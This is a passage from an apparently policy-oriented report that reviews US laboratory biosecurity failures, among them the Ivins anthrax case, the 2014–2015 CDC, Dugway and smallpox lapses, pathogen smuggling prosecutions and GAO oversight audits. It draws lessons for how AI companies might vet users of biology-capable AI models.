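In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorised a panel to review Ivins's psychiatric history. Six of its nine members were psychiatrists, and the others were a toxicologist and two people from the American Red Cross. Their job was to explain Ivins and draw lessons for preventing other attacks, and their chairman had consulted for the FBI on the investigation, so their report is not independent evidence of his guilt. It is much more useful for judging whether his employer should have trusted him. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) summarises the panel's conclusion that his long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from a security clearance and from work with dangerous pathogens.

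Some of the warning signs appeared before the Army hired Ivins. In the late 1970s he stole the laboratory notebooks of a woman he was obsessed with, to get back at her. About a year before he was hired, he began to see a psychiatrist, who saw a dangerous side of him that his colleagues never did. He left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms, but he gave the psychiatrist's name on disclosure forms and signed several waivers of his medical privacy. According to CBS News' *Panel*, the background investigators never interviewed the psychiatrist or looked at her records. The panel thought that Ivins would have lost his clearance, and with it his access to anthrax, if they had seen those records.

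More signs followed in the years just before the letters. In 2000 Ivins wrote to a former colleague about "incredible paranoid, delusional thoughts", and he stole another colleague's password to read her e-mail. A therapist later told a court that Ivins had plotted revenge with poison as far back as 2000. His employer could not easily have known what he told his therapists, and the colleague he wrote to had left USAMRIID in 1999. But the Army could have learned about his earlier treatment simply by following up on his own forms.

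The Army kept trusting Ivins after the attacks. Within months of the letters, he tested his building for anthrax without permission, found some in the area where he worked, cleaned it up and did not report it. In early 2002, the woman whose notebooks he had stolen told investigators she thought he was unstable. The Army still gave him a security clearance in September 2004, and it did not have to reinvestigate staff periodically until 2009.

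Accounts differ on when he lost access. CBS News reported that the Army took away his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, and suspended his access to all laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report an accident promptly. But *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008), from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a newspaper report that he kept laboratory access until 10 July 2008. Either way, he could work with anthrax for about six years after the attacks. The FBI was investigating him in secret for part of that time, and barring him from the laboratory would have warned him.

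Ivins presumably passed the FBI records check too, since it became a condition of access in 2003 and he kept his access. Seeing a psychiatrist by choice is not grounds for refusal, and if it were, scientists might avoid getting help.

Many of his colleagues could see without medical records that he was deteriorating in his last months at the institute. He once had a black eye from a drunken fall. Supervision failed because they neither reported what they saw nor did anything else about it, and selection failed because nobody contacted a psychiatrist whose name was on a form. An AI company could fail in the same way if it never called the references it asked applicants for, or never read the customer questions it stored.

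### Whether reliability checks predict harm

A personnel reliability programme is an employer's continuing assessment of whether its staff can be trusted with dangerous material. The Army runs one as part of what it calls biological surety, and issued revised rules for it on 28 July 2008, the day before Ivins died. As FAS described them, the rules deny access to people who act in an aggressive or threatening way. They also say that arrogance and inflexibility, which would describe a fair number of successful scientists, may disqualify someone, as may suspiciousness, hostility and extreme moods.

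The behavioural panel made 14 recommendations. The Washington Times (2011) reported that one was for the military to make access to medical records a condition of a security clearance. This alone would not have stopped Ivins, because he had already signed waivers that nobody used. The panel also proposed training background investigators to follow up on signs of mental illness, which addressed that failure more directly. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents followed in 2012.

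There is hardly any evidence that such checks predict deliberate harm. Good Morning America quoted the panel's finding that information about Ivins's disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record", but the panel was reading one man's file after the FBI had named him as a murderer. If it had read the files of several hundred other scientists in the same way, it might have found alarming histories among people who never hurt anyone. The panel did not try to write a profile of a bioterrorist, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed such a profile exists. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a formal national reliability programme in 2009, partly because it found little evidence such programmes could identify dangerous insiders.

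Even a very good psychological test would be poor at singling out future attackers, because they are so rare. Suppose that exactly one of the 8,902 people with approved access to select agents in 2024 will someday attempt an attack, and that a test flags 90% of future attackers and only 5% of everyone else. The test would probably flag the attacker, but it would also flag about 445 harmless people, so each flagged person would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of being the attacker. An employer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose hundreds of good scientists, and one that kept them all would have gained very little from the test. Hatfill, like those 445 people, was harmless but fit the profile of an attacker, because he had the access, the knowledge and the antibiotics.

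Specific threats are a better sign of danger than personality. On 9 July 2008 Ivins told a therapy group that he had a bulletproof vest, a list of co-workers who had wronged him and a plan to kill them. A social worker called the police, who took him to hospital the next day. According to Reynolds, the panel believed that only his commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting. This is the best evidence in the case that intervention can work, and it depended on someone reporting a specific threat. But the hospital found that he was no danger to himself or others and released him on 24 July, over his counsellor's objections. He took a fatal overdose about two days later.

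### Sabotage at Fort Detrick in 2025

A second case at Fort Detrick also involved apparent intent to harm, but on a much smaller scale. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs the Integrated Research Facility there, a BSL-4 laboratory that studies Ebola, Lassa fever and similar diseases. According to *NIH Halts Operations at US Biolab After Shocking Sabotage Incident* (Attkisson, 2025), NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced in May 2025 that a contractor had deliberately cut a hole in a co-worker's protective suit during a personal dispute. An unnamed health official gave Fox News a similar account, describing the two as researchers in a lovers' quarrel, and said the person responsible had lost their job.

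The incident happened on 10 March, but the government did not halt research at the facility until the end of April. The official said that the facility's director, Connie Schmaljohn, had not immediately reported it up the chain of command, and NIH placed her on leave. The official also described an earlier safety incident in November and blamed the previous administration for a poor safety culture. Blaming the previous administration is a political claim from an anonymous source, but a delay of about seven weeks is hard to defend whether or not the claim is true.

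The FBI investigated, but its findings did not become public. In March 2026 three members of Congress from Maryland were still asking for them, in a letter released by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). They also asked whether any safety procedures had changed. By then the government had lifted the halt and moved the facility to a different division of NIH.

If the official account is right, someone an institution had trusted to work in a BSL-4 laboratory used that access to endanger a colleague. Screeners cannot predict a quarrel between partners from criminal records, and probably no other check would have helped them predict this one. The case counts against the claim that people in institutions rarely misuse their access. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a mass attack, because the motive was personal and there was apparently one intended victim.

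### Missing plague samples and smuggling cases

Officials have treated several other cases as biosecurity threats without showing that anyone meant to cause harm. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and the FBI sent dozens of agents. Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it and said the agents had pressed him into it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. In December 2003 a jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about money from research contracts. Three counts concerned plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required permit. A judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

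Nobody has established what happened to the vials, so the case illustrates the risk of unreliable inventories but is not evidence of an attempted attack. It may also have discouraged other scientists from reporting missing samples, since the investigation that put Butler in prison began with his own report.

In 2025 federal prosecutors in Detroit brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers with links to the University of Michigan. The best known involved Yunqing Jian, a postdoctoral researcher there, and her boyfriend Zunyong Liu, a scientist at a Chinese university. Border officers had caught Liu at Detroit airport in 2024 with small samples of *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that causes head blight in wheat, barley, maize and rice. Prosecutors said the scientific literature classed it as a "potential agroterrorism weapon", according to MCAC's *2 Chinese nationals charged with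 smuggling ‘potential agroterrorism’ fungus into US*.

The fungus causes crop losses worth billions of dollars a year, but it is already widespread in the United States. An attacker could collect it from a diseased American wheat field and would gain little more from a few foreign samples. A foreign strain may have traits that local ones lack, which is one reason for requiring a permit, and Jian did not have one. Rapid City Post's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* reported that she apologised and said her work was meant to protect crops.

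In November 2025 Jian pleaded guilty to smuggling and to lying to FBI agents, according to the Department of Justice. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the judge sentenced her to the five months she had already served and called the case "very strange" and Jian an "incredibly accomplished researcher". The government then deported her, and CBS News' *Chinese national who smuggled pathogens into Michigan has been deported, FBI says* reported that Liu had returned to China. The light sentence suggests that the court did not believe she was preparing an attack on American farms.

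The material in the second Michigan case was even less alarming. Chengxuan Han, a researcher from Wuhan, had sent biological material related to her work on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm widely used in teaching and research. She pleaded guilty to three smuggling charges and to lying to border officers, and was sentenced to the three months she had already spent in custody, according to the Department of Justice's *Alien from Wuhan, China Sentenced for Smuggling Biological Materials into the U.S*. Newsday (2025) reported that her judge said the material "was not a threat at all". In November prosecutors charged three more Chinese scholars from a University of Michigan laboratory with conspiring to smuggle biological materials. The Department of Justice's *Three Chinese National Scholars from University of Michigan Laboratory Charged* called this the latest in "a long string of cases" linked to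 the university.

These cases are weak evidence about whether scientists misuse pathogens, but they are relevant to leakage. Butler, Jian and Han all broke rules on moving biological material, apparently for the sake of research, and Jian and Han also lied to officials. A scientist who lends a model login to a collaborator overseas would be doing much the same thing, and might think it just as harmless. Vetting for bad intentions would miss this kind of rule-breaking.

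The number of prosecutions is also a poor measure of how often scientists break the rules, because it depends on what prosecutors choose to pursue. In June 2026 the same Detroit office charged two NIH virologists, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, with conspiring to smuggle monkeypox virus, the cause of mpox, and with lying about it, according to the Department of Justice's *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*. Houghton and Allen (2026), in *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, described the charges as part of a rising number of arrests and public attacks on federal virus researchers. They interviewed a dozen scientists, who said that Munster's samples were inactivated, so the virus could no longer infect anyone, and that any offence seemed to be a matter of paperwork. Some of his colleagues were still annoyed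 with him for giving an argument to people who want to stop such research. The paperwork matters because a border officer cannot tell by looking at a vial whether the virus inside is dead, and has to rely on the documents and on the laboratory that inactivated it.

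## Live anthrax and forgotten smallpox in US government laboratories, 2014 and 2015

In 2014 and 2015, the CDC, which helps run the Federal Select Agent Program, and the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax that they wrongly believed was dead. Scientists who receive a supposedly dead sample rely on the sender's paperwork as much as border officers do. The CDC also shipped a flu sample contaminated with a much more dangerous strain, and smallpox turned up in a storeroom at NIH. Nobody seems to have meant any harm, so these cases are evidence about accidents and leakage at institutions that would pass almost any vetting, but not much about misuse.

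### Anthrax at the CDC

On 5 June 2014 a scientist in a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify bacteria. The test involved killing samples of anthrax and seven other select agents, then moving them to laboratories with lower containment. The killing method came from colleagues who had used it on *Brucella*, which, unlike anthrax, does not form tough spores. The scientist assumed it would also work on anthrax. After checking for growth at 24 hours instead of the recommended 48 and seeing none, the scientist moved the samples.

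The scientist meant to sterilise the test plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June a colleague found anthrax growing on one of them. The CDC investigated its own laboratory and concluded that nobody would have discovered the problem if the plates had gone into the steriliser as planned (CDC, 2014).

CDC mainly blamed the lack of an approved written plan for the experiment. The scientist was relatively new and had never done this procedure with a dangerous agent, and the supervisor had asked for virulent strains when harmless ones would have worked. The receiving laboratories had no rule requiring written proof that a sample was dead. Identifying who had been exposed was also hard, partly because staff sometimes followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards. House committee staff (2016)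 later reported that 81 employees were potentially exposed. None fell ill, and follow-up tests suggested that the treatment had killed all or nearly all of the anthrax.

The same CDC laboratory had sent out live anthrax in 2006, and one of the recipients, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had found it by testing. The CDC laboratory then began to require its lead scientist's signature before transfers, but it wrote the rule for DNA samples, so the rule did not cover the 2014 samples, which were proteins. CDC announced agency-wide reforms after the 2014 incident, but five months later, that December, it moved possibly live Ebola virus from a BSL-4 laboratory to a BSL-2 one.

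### H5N1 in a flu sample

As CDC was finishing its anthrax report, its leaders learned of another mistake, from January. A CDC flu laboratory had contaminated a culture of H9N2, a bird flu that is mild in poultry, with a strain of H5N1 that is highly dangerous to both poultry and people. This most likely happened on a morning when one scientist was growing both viruses. Handling one, cleaning the cabinet and then handling the other should have taken at least 90 minutes, but door and freezer records showed that the scientist had 51 minutes at most, including time for a shower on the way out. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The laboratory had no written procedure for the work, and the scientist had kept no notes.

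In March CDC sent part of the culture to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in Georgia as ordinary H9N2. Chickens there died when they should have survived, so the laboratory tested the sample, and on 23 May it told CDC that the sample contained H5N1. The CDC team leader confirmed the contamination the same day but did not tell any superiors, reasoning that the virus had never left proper containment. A second CDC team working with the culture learned of the contamination a month later, when it asked about odd results. CDC's senior leaders heard on 9 July, nearly seven weeks after the warning.

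CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) attributed the delay to poor judgement and unclear rules. The Federal Select Agent Program's guidance, which CDC itself had helped to write, did not specify that an unauthorised transfer counted as a reportable release.

CDC knows of nobody who was exposed, and existing safety rules were part of the reason. US laboratories have to handle all foreign bird flu, mild or severe, at BSL-3 with extra precautions, so both laboratories were already working as if the sample might be dangerous, whether or not its label was right.

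### Smallpox in a cold room

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, was preparing for a move and opened some cardboard boxes at the back of a shared cold room. The 12 boxes held 327 glass vials dated from 1946 to 1964. Six vials contained smallpox virus, and tests showed that it was still viable in at least two. Under an international agreement, only the CDC and one Russian institute were supposed to have the virus.

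The CDC investigated with the FBI (CDC, 2014). The campus had a fence and guards, and the building contained a registered select agent laboratory with controlled access. But staff said the cold room had never been locked as far as they knew, and nobody kept an inventory or a record of who went in. NIH safety staff visited the laboratories every year but, to the researchers' knowledge, had never inspected the cold rooms. The scientist who found the vials had first seen the boxes in 1992 but had never looked inside them before the discovery.

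Staff also handled the vials poorly after discovering them. An FDA official carried them to another building in a cardboard box and heard them clinking on the way. Investigators later found one vial broken, though it probably held harmless material. If a smallpox vial had broken, nothing would have contained the virus.

The two agencies had missed several chances to find the vials. FDA (2016) acknowledged that it had not done a full inventory when smallpox was eradicated in 1980, or when the Federal Select Agent Program began in 2003. NIH came across unregistered plague in 2011 and unregistered anthrax in 2012, some of it in an FDA laboratory in the same building as the smallpox. It responded to the anthrax by searching laboratories known to work with anthrax. A panel that NIH appointed concluded that officials had dealt with such lapses one at a time and had not looked for a systemic problem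 (CIDRAP, *Panel's smallpox sample probe yields policy recommendations, lingering questions*). When NIH searched all its laboratories in 2014, it found botulinum, plague and ricin in the wrong places.

The panel never learned who had owned the vials. In *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus*, Bernard reported no sign of malicious intent and no harm to anyone's health. But the numbering on the boxes suggested that at least two more boxes had once existed, and nobody has accounted for them. They may have been thrown away decades ago, or someone may have taken them.

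### Dugway's death certificates

Dugway used radiation to kill anthrax spores, then supplied them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. Between 2004 and 2015 it made 86 batches, found no live spores when it tested them, and issued a "death certificate" for each. Hassell (2015), in *Opening Statement*, told Congress on behalf of the Defense Department that the problem came to light in May 2015, when a private company competing for a contract tested its sample before using it and live anthrax grew.

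Dugway still had 33 of the 86 batches, and when it retested them, 17 contained live spores. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), samples from those 17 had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO reports 575 shipments. Nobody could retest the 53 batches no longer in stock, so the true figures may be higher.

The Defense Department's first review, released in July 2015, mostly blamed the live anthrax shipments on gaps in the science. It found that laboratories had no validated standards for killing spores or for checking that they were dead. *Pentagon broader technical issue to blame for Dugway live anthrax shipments* (Fox 13, 2015) reported the review's conclusion that workers had followed their own protocols correctly. The House Armed Services Committee said it was dissatisfied with the level of detail.

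The Army's investigation that December was much harsher. It found that staff had not always followed the rules, that some had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the death certificates, and that managers had played down earlier incidents or blamed outsiders. Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016) added that Dugway's biosafety officer lacked the education and training for the job. The Army named 12 people it should consider holding accountable, including two former commanders, but it could not show that any one failure had caused the shipments.

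Part of the problem really was technical. A laboratory that tests a whole batch has nothing left to ship, so it tests only some of it. Suppose a batch contains n live spores, scattered at random, and the laboratory tests a fraction f of it with a perfect test. The chance of missing every live spore is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a batch contains ten live spores and the laboratory tests 5% of it, the test will miss all ten about 60% of the time. The Army also thought that spores damaged by radiation might repair themselves after the test, though nobody had studied this properly.

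These difficulties do not explain why the problem was confined to Dugway. Three other Defense Department laboratories also killed anthrax with radiation, and none of their 63 remaining batches tested positive for live spores. Hassell said Dugway's large batches, small test samples and short wait before testing may have made live spores easier to miss. All four were established military laboratories, so a customer could not have known from their credentials which one to worry about.

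Inspections did not reveal the difference either. The Army found that inspectors came only every two to three years and did not review how Dugway produced its samples. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back work with select agents during them.

### How trust spread the mistakes

In the Dugway case and both CDC cases, the recipients relied on the sender to say what was in the sample. This affected how carefully they handled it, since people take fewer precautions with anthrax they believe to be dead. It also affected who could have it, because US rules require a laboratory to register to hold even one live anthrax spore, but not to hold dead anthrax. Sosin (2015) told Congress in *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Shipments* that Dugway's live samples had gone to many places that were not approved to have any select agent.

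Of the 192 recipients known by July 2015, 86 had received their samples from Dugway, and the other 106 had each received theirs from one of those 86. More than half were therefore relying on a certificate from a laboratory they had not dealt with. An approved user of an AI model could similarly spread a mistake by passing an answer to partners who assume that somebody has already judged it safe to share.

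These failures came to light mostly by chance, and regulators' inspections caught none of them. The CDC found its live anthrax because a door stuck, and the FDA found smallpox because it was moving out of a laboratory. Recipients caught the other two, one after its chickens died and the other, a company, by testing the sample Dugway had sent it. Before that test, nobody could have reported Dugway's shipments to the Federal Select Agent Program, so the official count of releases did not include about a decade of live anthrax shipments.

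However, nobody is known to have been infected in these incidents. After the Dugway discovery, doctors put 31 people on preventive treatment, and Sosin said that no researcher who had worked with the samples since 2004 had been diagnosed with anthrax. The live spores were few and in liquid, which makes them hard to inhale, and Dugway had packed the vials securely. Once the failures came to light, the agencies traced the people and samples involved and published findings that were often embarrassing. Someone working alone at home would probably have had no customer to test the sample or investigator to follow it up.

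These are real advantages, but they do more to limit the damage from a mistake than to prevent one. Credentials also made the Dugway mistake much bigger, because hardly any of the 194 laboratories that received live anthrax would have accepted it from an unknown individual. The lack of infections is reassuring about weak samples of anthrax, which does not usually spread between people, but much less so about smallpox, which does. The smallpox stayed in its vials for decades, though nobody was making sure that it did.

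### Reforms and a later suspension

CDC closed the two laboratories responsible, temporarily stopped moving biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and put one official in charge of laboratory safety. The FDA took a full inventory and now requires a named person to be responsible for each storage unit that holds hazardous agents. It did not finish its own review until December 2016. The Defense Department stopped making and shipping killed anthrax while it worked on better standards, and put the Army in charge of biosafety across its laboratories. CDC suspended Dugway's registration in August 2015, after Army investigators found contamination outside the safety equipment there.

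Sosin said that inspectors had begun to put more emphasis on watching whether staff followed their safety plans. In January 2017, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2017) added "enhanced biosafety requirements" to the select agent regulations. GAO audited the agencies' reforms.

In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised laboratory wastewater at USAMRIID, the Army institute where Bruce Ivins had worked, flooded and failed, and the institute switched to a chemical system. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019) reported that the Federal Select Agent Program suspended the institute's registration on 18 July 2019, which stopped its work with select agents. Gizmodo reported that an inspection that June had found inadequate wastewater treatment and a lack of regular staff retraining. The Program partly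 lifted the suspension in November and fully restored the registration in March 2020. The U.S. Army said that nobody had been at risk and that no infectious agents had been detected outside containment.

The suspension shows that the Program was willing to stop work at one of the country's most important biodefence institutes before anyone was known to be ill. But it came 14 months after the plant failed, and the earlier inspections look weak. KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* quotes the director of CDC's select agent programme, Samuel Edwin, as saying inspectors visited the plant every year and saw no problems. Edwin had previously spent eight years in charge of USAMRIID's compliance with the same rules. Regulators often hire from the places they regulate because few others know the work, but this makes independent scrutiny harder.

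The government has been slower to deal with forgotten vials. In 2024 regulators proposed requiring immediate reports of such discoveries, along with many other changes. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) described its provisions on discoveries partly as writing existing practice into the regulations. Commenters largely supported the changes to the list of agents but objected to many of the others. In December 2024 the two departments finalised only the changes to the list, and HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024) left the rest to a separate regulatory action. A reporting rule would not have revealed the smallpox any sooner, because NIH notified the FBI and CDC on the day the FDA scientist opened the boxes, about 22 years after he first saw them.

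## What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited the oversight of laboratories like these for nearly 20 years. It works for Congress, so it does not answer to the departments whose laboratories and regulators it examines. A congressional committee usually requests a review. GAO's auditors then read the rules, check records, interview officials and occasionally go undercover. Agencies can ignore GAO's recommendations, but GAO tracks which ones they carry out.

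Requests for GAO reviews tend to follow problems. For example, GAO undertook one 2016 review because of the safety lapses of 2014 and 2015. Its reviews are therefore useful for finding weaknesses in oversight but are a poor guide to how common those weaknesses are.

### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a feverish illness that can last for months, after helping with an experiment on *Brucella* and cleaning the equipment. The worker had experience with the equipment but not with the organism, and the diagnosis took about two months. The university was registered to hold the bacterium, which was a select agent. Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, described the case to a House subcommittee in October 2007.

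The university should have told the CDC immediately, but it did so a year later, in April 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, had asked for the university's records. Further documents showed that other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which the university had also not reported. The CDC suspended all of the university's work with select agents that summer, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

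Rhodes told the subcommittee that laboratories were confused about what counted as an exposure, since a blood test can show that someone has come into contact with a microbe without ever falling ill. That confusion might excuse not reporting the Q fever, but it does not excuse not reporting the brucellosis, because a diagnosed infection is clearly an exposure.

The episode is strong evidence against taking self-reported figures at face value. Texas A&M, a registered entity, left an infection out of the official record, and an outside group uncovered it through a records request. The group could get the documents largely because Texas A&M is a public university. A private company would usually not have had to release them, and many of the organisations that want access to biological AI are private companies.

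### The missing count of laboratories

Rhodes also told Congress that nobody knew how many high-containment (BSL-3 and BSL-4) laboratories the country had. GAO had asked a dozen federal agencies, and none was responsible for keeping count. Laboratories that hold select agents must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, but the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, for example, is not a select agent, so a laboratory can study it at BSL-3 without registering.

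GAO reached the same conclusion in a fuller report in 2009. The number of registered BSL-3 laboratories alone had more than tripled, from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008 (one registered entity can run several laboratories). Much of the growth followed the anthrax letters, and GAO found no national strategy behind it. It recommended that the government put one body in charge of counting the laboratories, determining how many the country needed and assessing their combined risk.

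Combined risk can rise even if every laboratory is as careful as before. If each laboratory has a chance p of a serious accident in a given year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident among n laboratories is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year, an invented figure. With 415 laboratories, the chance of at least one serious accident in a year is about 34%. With 1,362, it is about 74%, even though an inspector who visited the laboratories one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

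GAO repeated its criticism in July 2014, the week after CDC stopped shipping dangerous material. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported GAO's finding that oversight was still fragmented and relied on laboratories to police themselves. GAO made the recommendation again in 2023, this time mentioning privately funded research. The government had not acted on it by December 2025.

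The missing count also affects anyone who vets laboratories for other purposes, such as an AI company checking an applicant's safety record. The company cannot consult a national register of high-containment laboratories because none exists. It can ask whether the applicant has registered for select agents, but many legitimate biology customers will have no reason to register.

### Missing reports and an inspector with its own laboratories

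The first of GAO's two 2016 reviews covered eight departments and 15 agencies within them that run high-containment laboratories. Some had no rule requiring laboratories to report incidents to senior officials. Some inspected their laboratories but did not routinely report the results to senior officials. The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CDC, NIH and FDA, were carrying out the recommendations of earlier safety reviews but had not set deadlines for all of them.

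The second review, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), covered incomplete inactivation, or failed attempts to kill a pathogen, as at Dugway. GAO could not establish how many such incidents had happened between 2003 and 2015. One key reason was that the Federal Select Agent Program did not ask laboratories to identify them on its reporting form. The Program initially identified 10 incidents and GAO found another 11, so the regulator had recognised fewer than half of the known cases. Revised regulations in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens.

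In 2017 GAO examined the Program itself. CDC and APHIS run the Program and also own laboratories that it inspects. GAO found that they had taken some steps to limit this conflict of interest, such as having APHIS lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, but mostly after others raised concerns. According to The Scientist's *Report security lapses in handling of deadly pathogens*, GAO concluded that the Program, which then oversaw 276 laboratories, "does not meet our key elements of effective oversight", which include independence.

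This finding concerns the Program's structure. GAO did not show that inspectors had been lenient with their own agencies. The Program's suspension of USAMRIID in 2019 does not show whether they were, because the Army does not help run the Program.

The same review gave another example of recipients trusting a label. In November 2016, the Department of Homeland Security discovered that a private laboratory had mistakenly sent a toxic form of ricin to one of the department's training centres several times since 2011, according to Food Safety News' *GAO says USDA needs to tighten up policies at certain labs* (2017). The shipments may have put trainees at risk for about five years.

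### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

GAO's later reviews covered a small and much-disputed part of gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Most gain-of-function research is harmless. The disputed experiments could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease in people, and GAO calls them gain-of-function research of concern.

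In 2023 GAO examined how HHS reviewed proposals to work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful and which could cause a pandemic. It recommended that HHS define its terms, so that officials would send the right proposals for review, and tell the public more about who reviewed them. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the two recommendations, and by December 2025 it had not carried out either one.

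GAO's *High Risk Research*, published in January 2026, covered some of the same topics. The auditors read 11 scientific publications and seven policy reports, interviewed eight experts, and studied the review procedures at four HHS agencies. Neither the publications and reports nor seven of the eight experts identified an outbreak or illness that had definitely come from gain-of-function research of concern. The eighth expert believed such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. There was broad agreement that the research was risky, but the experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

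GAO found that the agencies' procedures generally followed accepted principles of risk assessment. But it reviewed only the steps before officials approve a project, so its finding does not cover whether scientists keep to the safety plans they submit.

NIH officials told the Government Accountability Office that they supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on select agents covered by the government's rules on dual-use research. In the roughly seven years from 2018, NIH sent only four projects to the department-level review for enhanced pathogens. Scientists changed three of them to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. FDA officials said they had never refused a pathogen project because of its risks.

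These numbers could mean that very few projects are dangerous enough for the higher review, or that the agencies fail to recognise some of the dangerous ones. Scientists can also drop the risky part of a proposal before it reaches that review, in which case the system is working but the count doesn't show it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because HHS agencies share much of the relevant information with other parts of the government but not the public. GAO recommended publishing more of it. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised to be open about the scope of the research once a new federal policy was in place.

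According to the January report, GAO had made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over the previous decade, and agencies had implemented all but nine (about 84%) by December 2025. This is evidence that government institutions correct faults once someone points them out. But each recommendation counts equally in that figure, whether it calls for rewriting a form or creating a national body, and the nine outstanding ones include some of the largest changes GAO has asked for.

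### Safety rules on paper in other countries

AI companies also have customers outside the United States, where American laboratory rules do not apply. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (February 2026) compared ten members of the G20 group of large economies with the United States. GAO searched each member's published laws, policies and guidelines for counterparts to ten key components of American guidance. Nine of the ten members had documents comparable to at least one component, which is an easy standard to meet, and how closely the documents matched varied widely.

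The United States also sets extra precautions for high-risk agents such as Ebola virus. Documents from Australia, Canada and China had similar language on most of these precautions. According to CIDRAP's *Federal report*, GAO acknowledged that some members might have guidance it had not seen. It sent each member the relevant extracts, and seven replied with comments.

GAO did not evaluate whether any of these countries enforces its rules. The review can therefore identify a country that seems to lack a rule, but a good match is little evidence of what happens in its laboratories, since the Army's failures at Dugway occurred despite its rules.

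### Laboratory equipment sold to the public

*Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, is GAO's most direct evidence on leakage, though it is about equipment rather than pathogens. HHS and the Department of Agriculture sold 1,316 pieces of unneeded laboratory equipment in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Nine of these, all freeze dryers or mass spectrometers, were on the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. The government controls these machines because they could help a country develop biological weapons or gain a military advantage. The buyers were individuals and companies in the United States and Canada, and some appeared to be resellers.

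The list restricts exports, so selling such a machine to an American is not necessarily illegal. But federal regulations required the two departments to tell the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles the government's surplus property, that the nine items were on the list. GAO found that they had not done so because HHS's policy did not include the requirement and GSA's computer system had no field for the information. A buyer might therefore have shipped a machine abroad without realising that it needed a licence.

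Neither department had assessed the biosecurity risks of getting rid of equipment. They had focused on decontamination, a sensible biosafety measure that keeps a used machine from infecting its next owner. But a decontaminated machine can still help someone make a weapon, and its memory may hold sensitive information.

GAO investigators also tested the system undercover. They used fictitious identities, including that of a non-profit organisation, to acquire four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk, according to CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. This should worry anyone who vets AI customers, because a non-profit that did not exist had passed for a suitable recipient.

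The count of nine controlled items may understate the problem. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, most of the experts GAO consulted identified 16 other types of equipment that could pose a risk but were not on the control list.

GAO asked GSA to create a standard way of flagging controlled equipment, and asked HHS to add the requirement to its policy. It also recommended that HHS and the Department of Agriculture regularly assess the risks of their sales and work to reduce those risks. All three agencies generally agreed, and the committee said HHS had already started to act.

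In its headline, the committee said the sales exposed the country to a "severe bioterrorism threat", which is stronger than the evidence supports. Nine items are 0.7% of the total, and GAO did not report that any buyer had planned harm. A determined buyer could probably find similar machines second-hand elsewhere, so the government sales may add little to what such a buyer could do. But GAO did establish that equipment moved from vetted institutions to unvetted buyers without theft or employee corruption. Staff sold it through the normal channels because nobody was responsible for checking who the buyers were.

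GAO had reported a very similar problem 23 years earlier. *Pentagon sold bio lab gear online* (2003) described how GAO set up a fictitious company and bought surplus biological equipment and protective clothing from the Defense Department over the internet for "pennies on the dollar". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the Pentagon had approved the company's paperwork because nothing in it looked suspicious. GAO also found that some real buyers had resold such equipment abroad. The 2003 case concerned a different department, and HHS and the Department of Agriculture seem not to have learned from it.

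### Gaps in control and rates of harm

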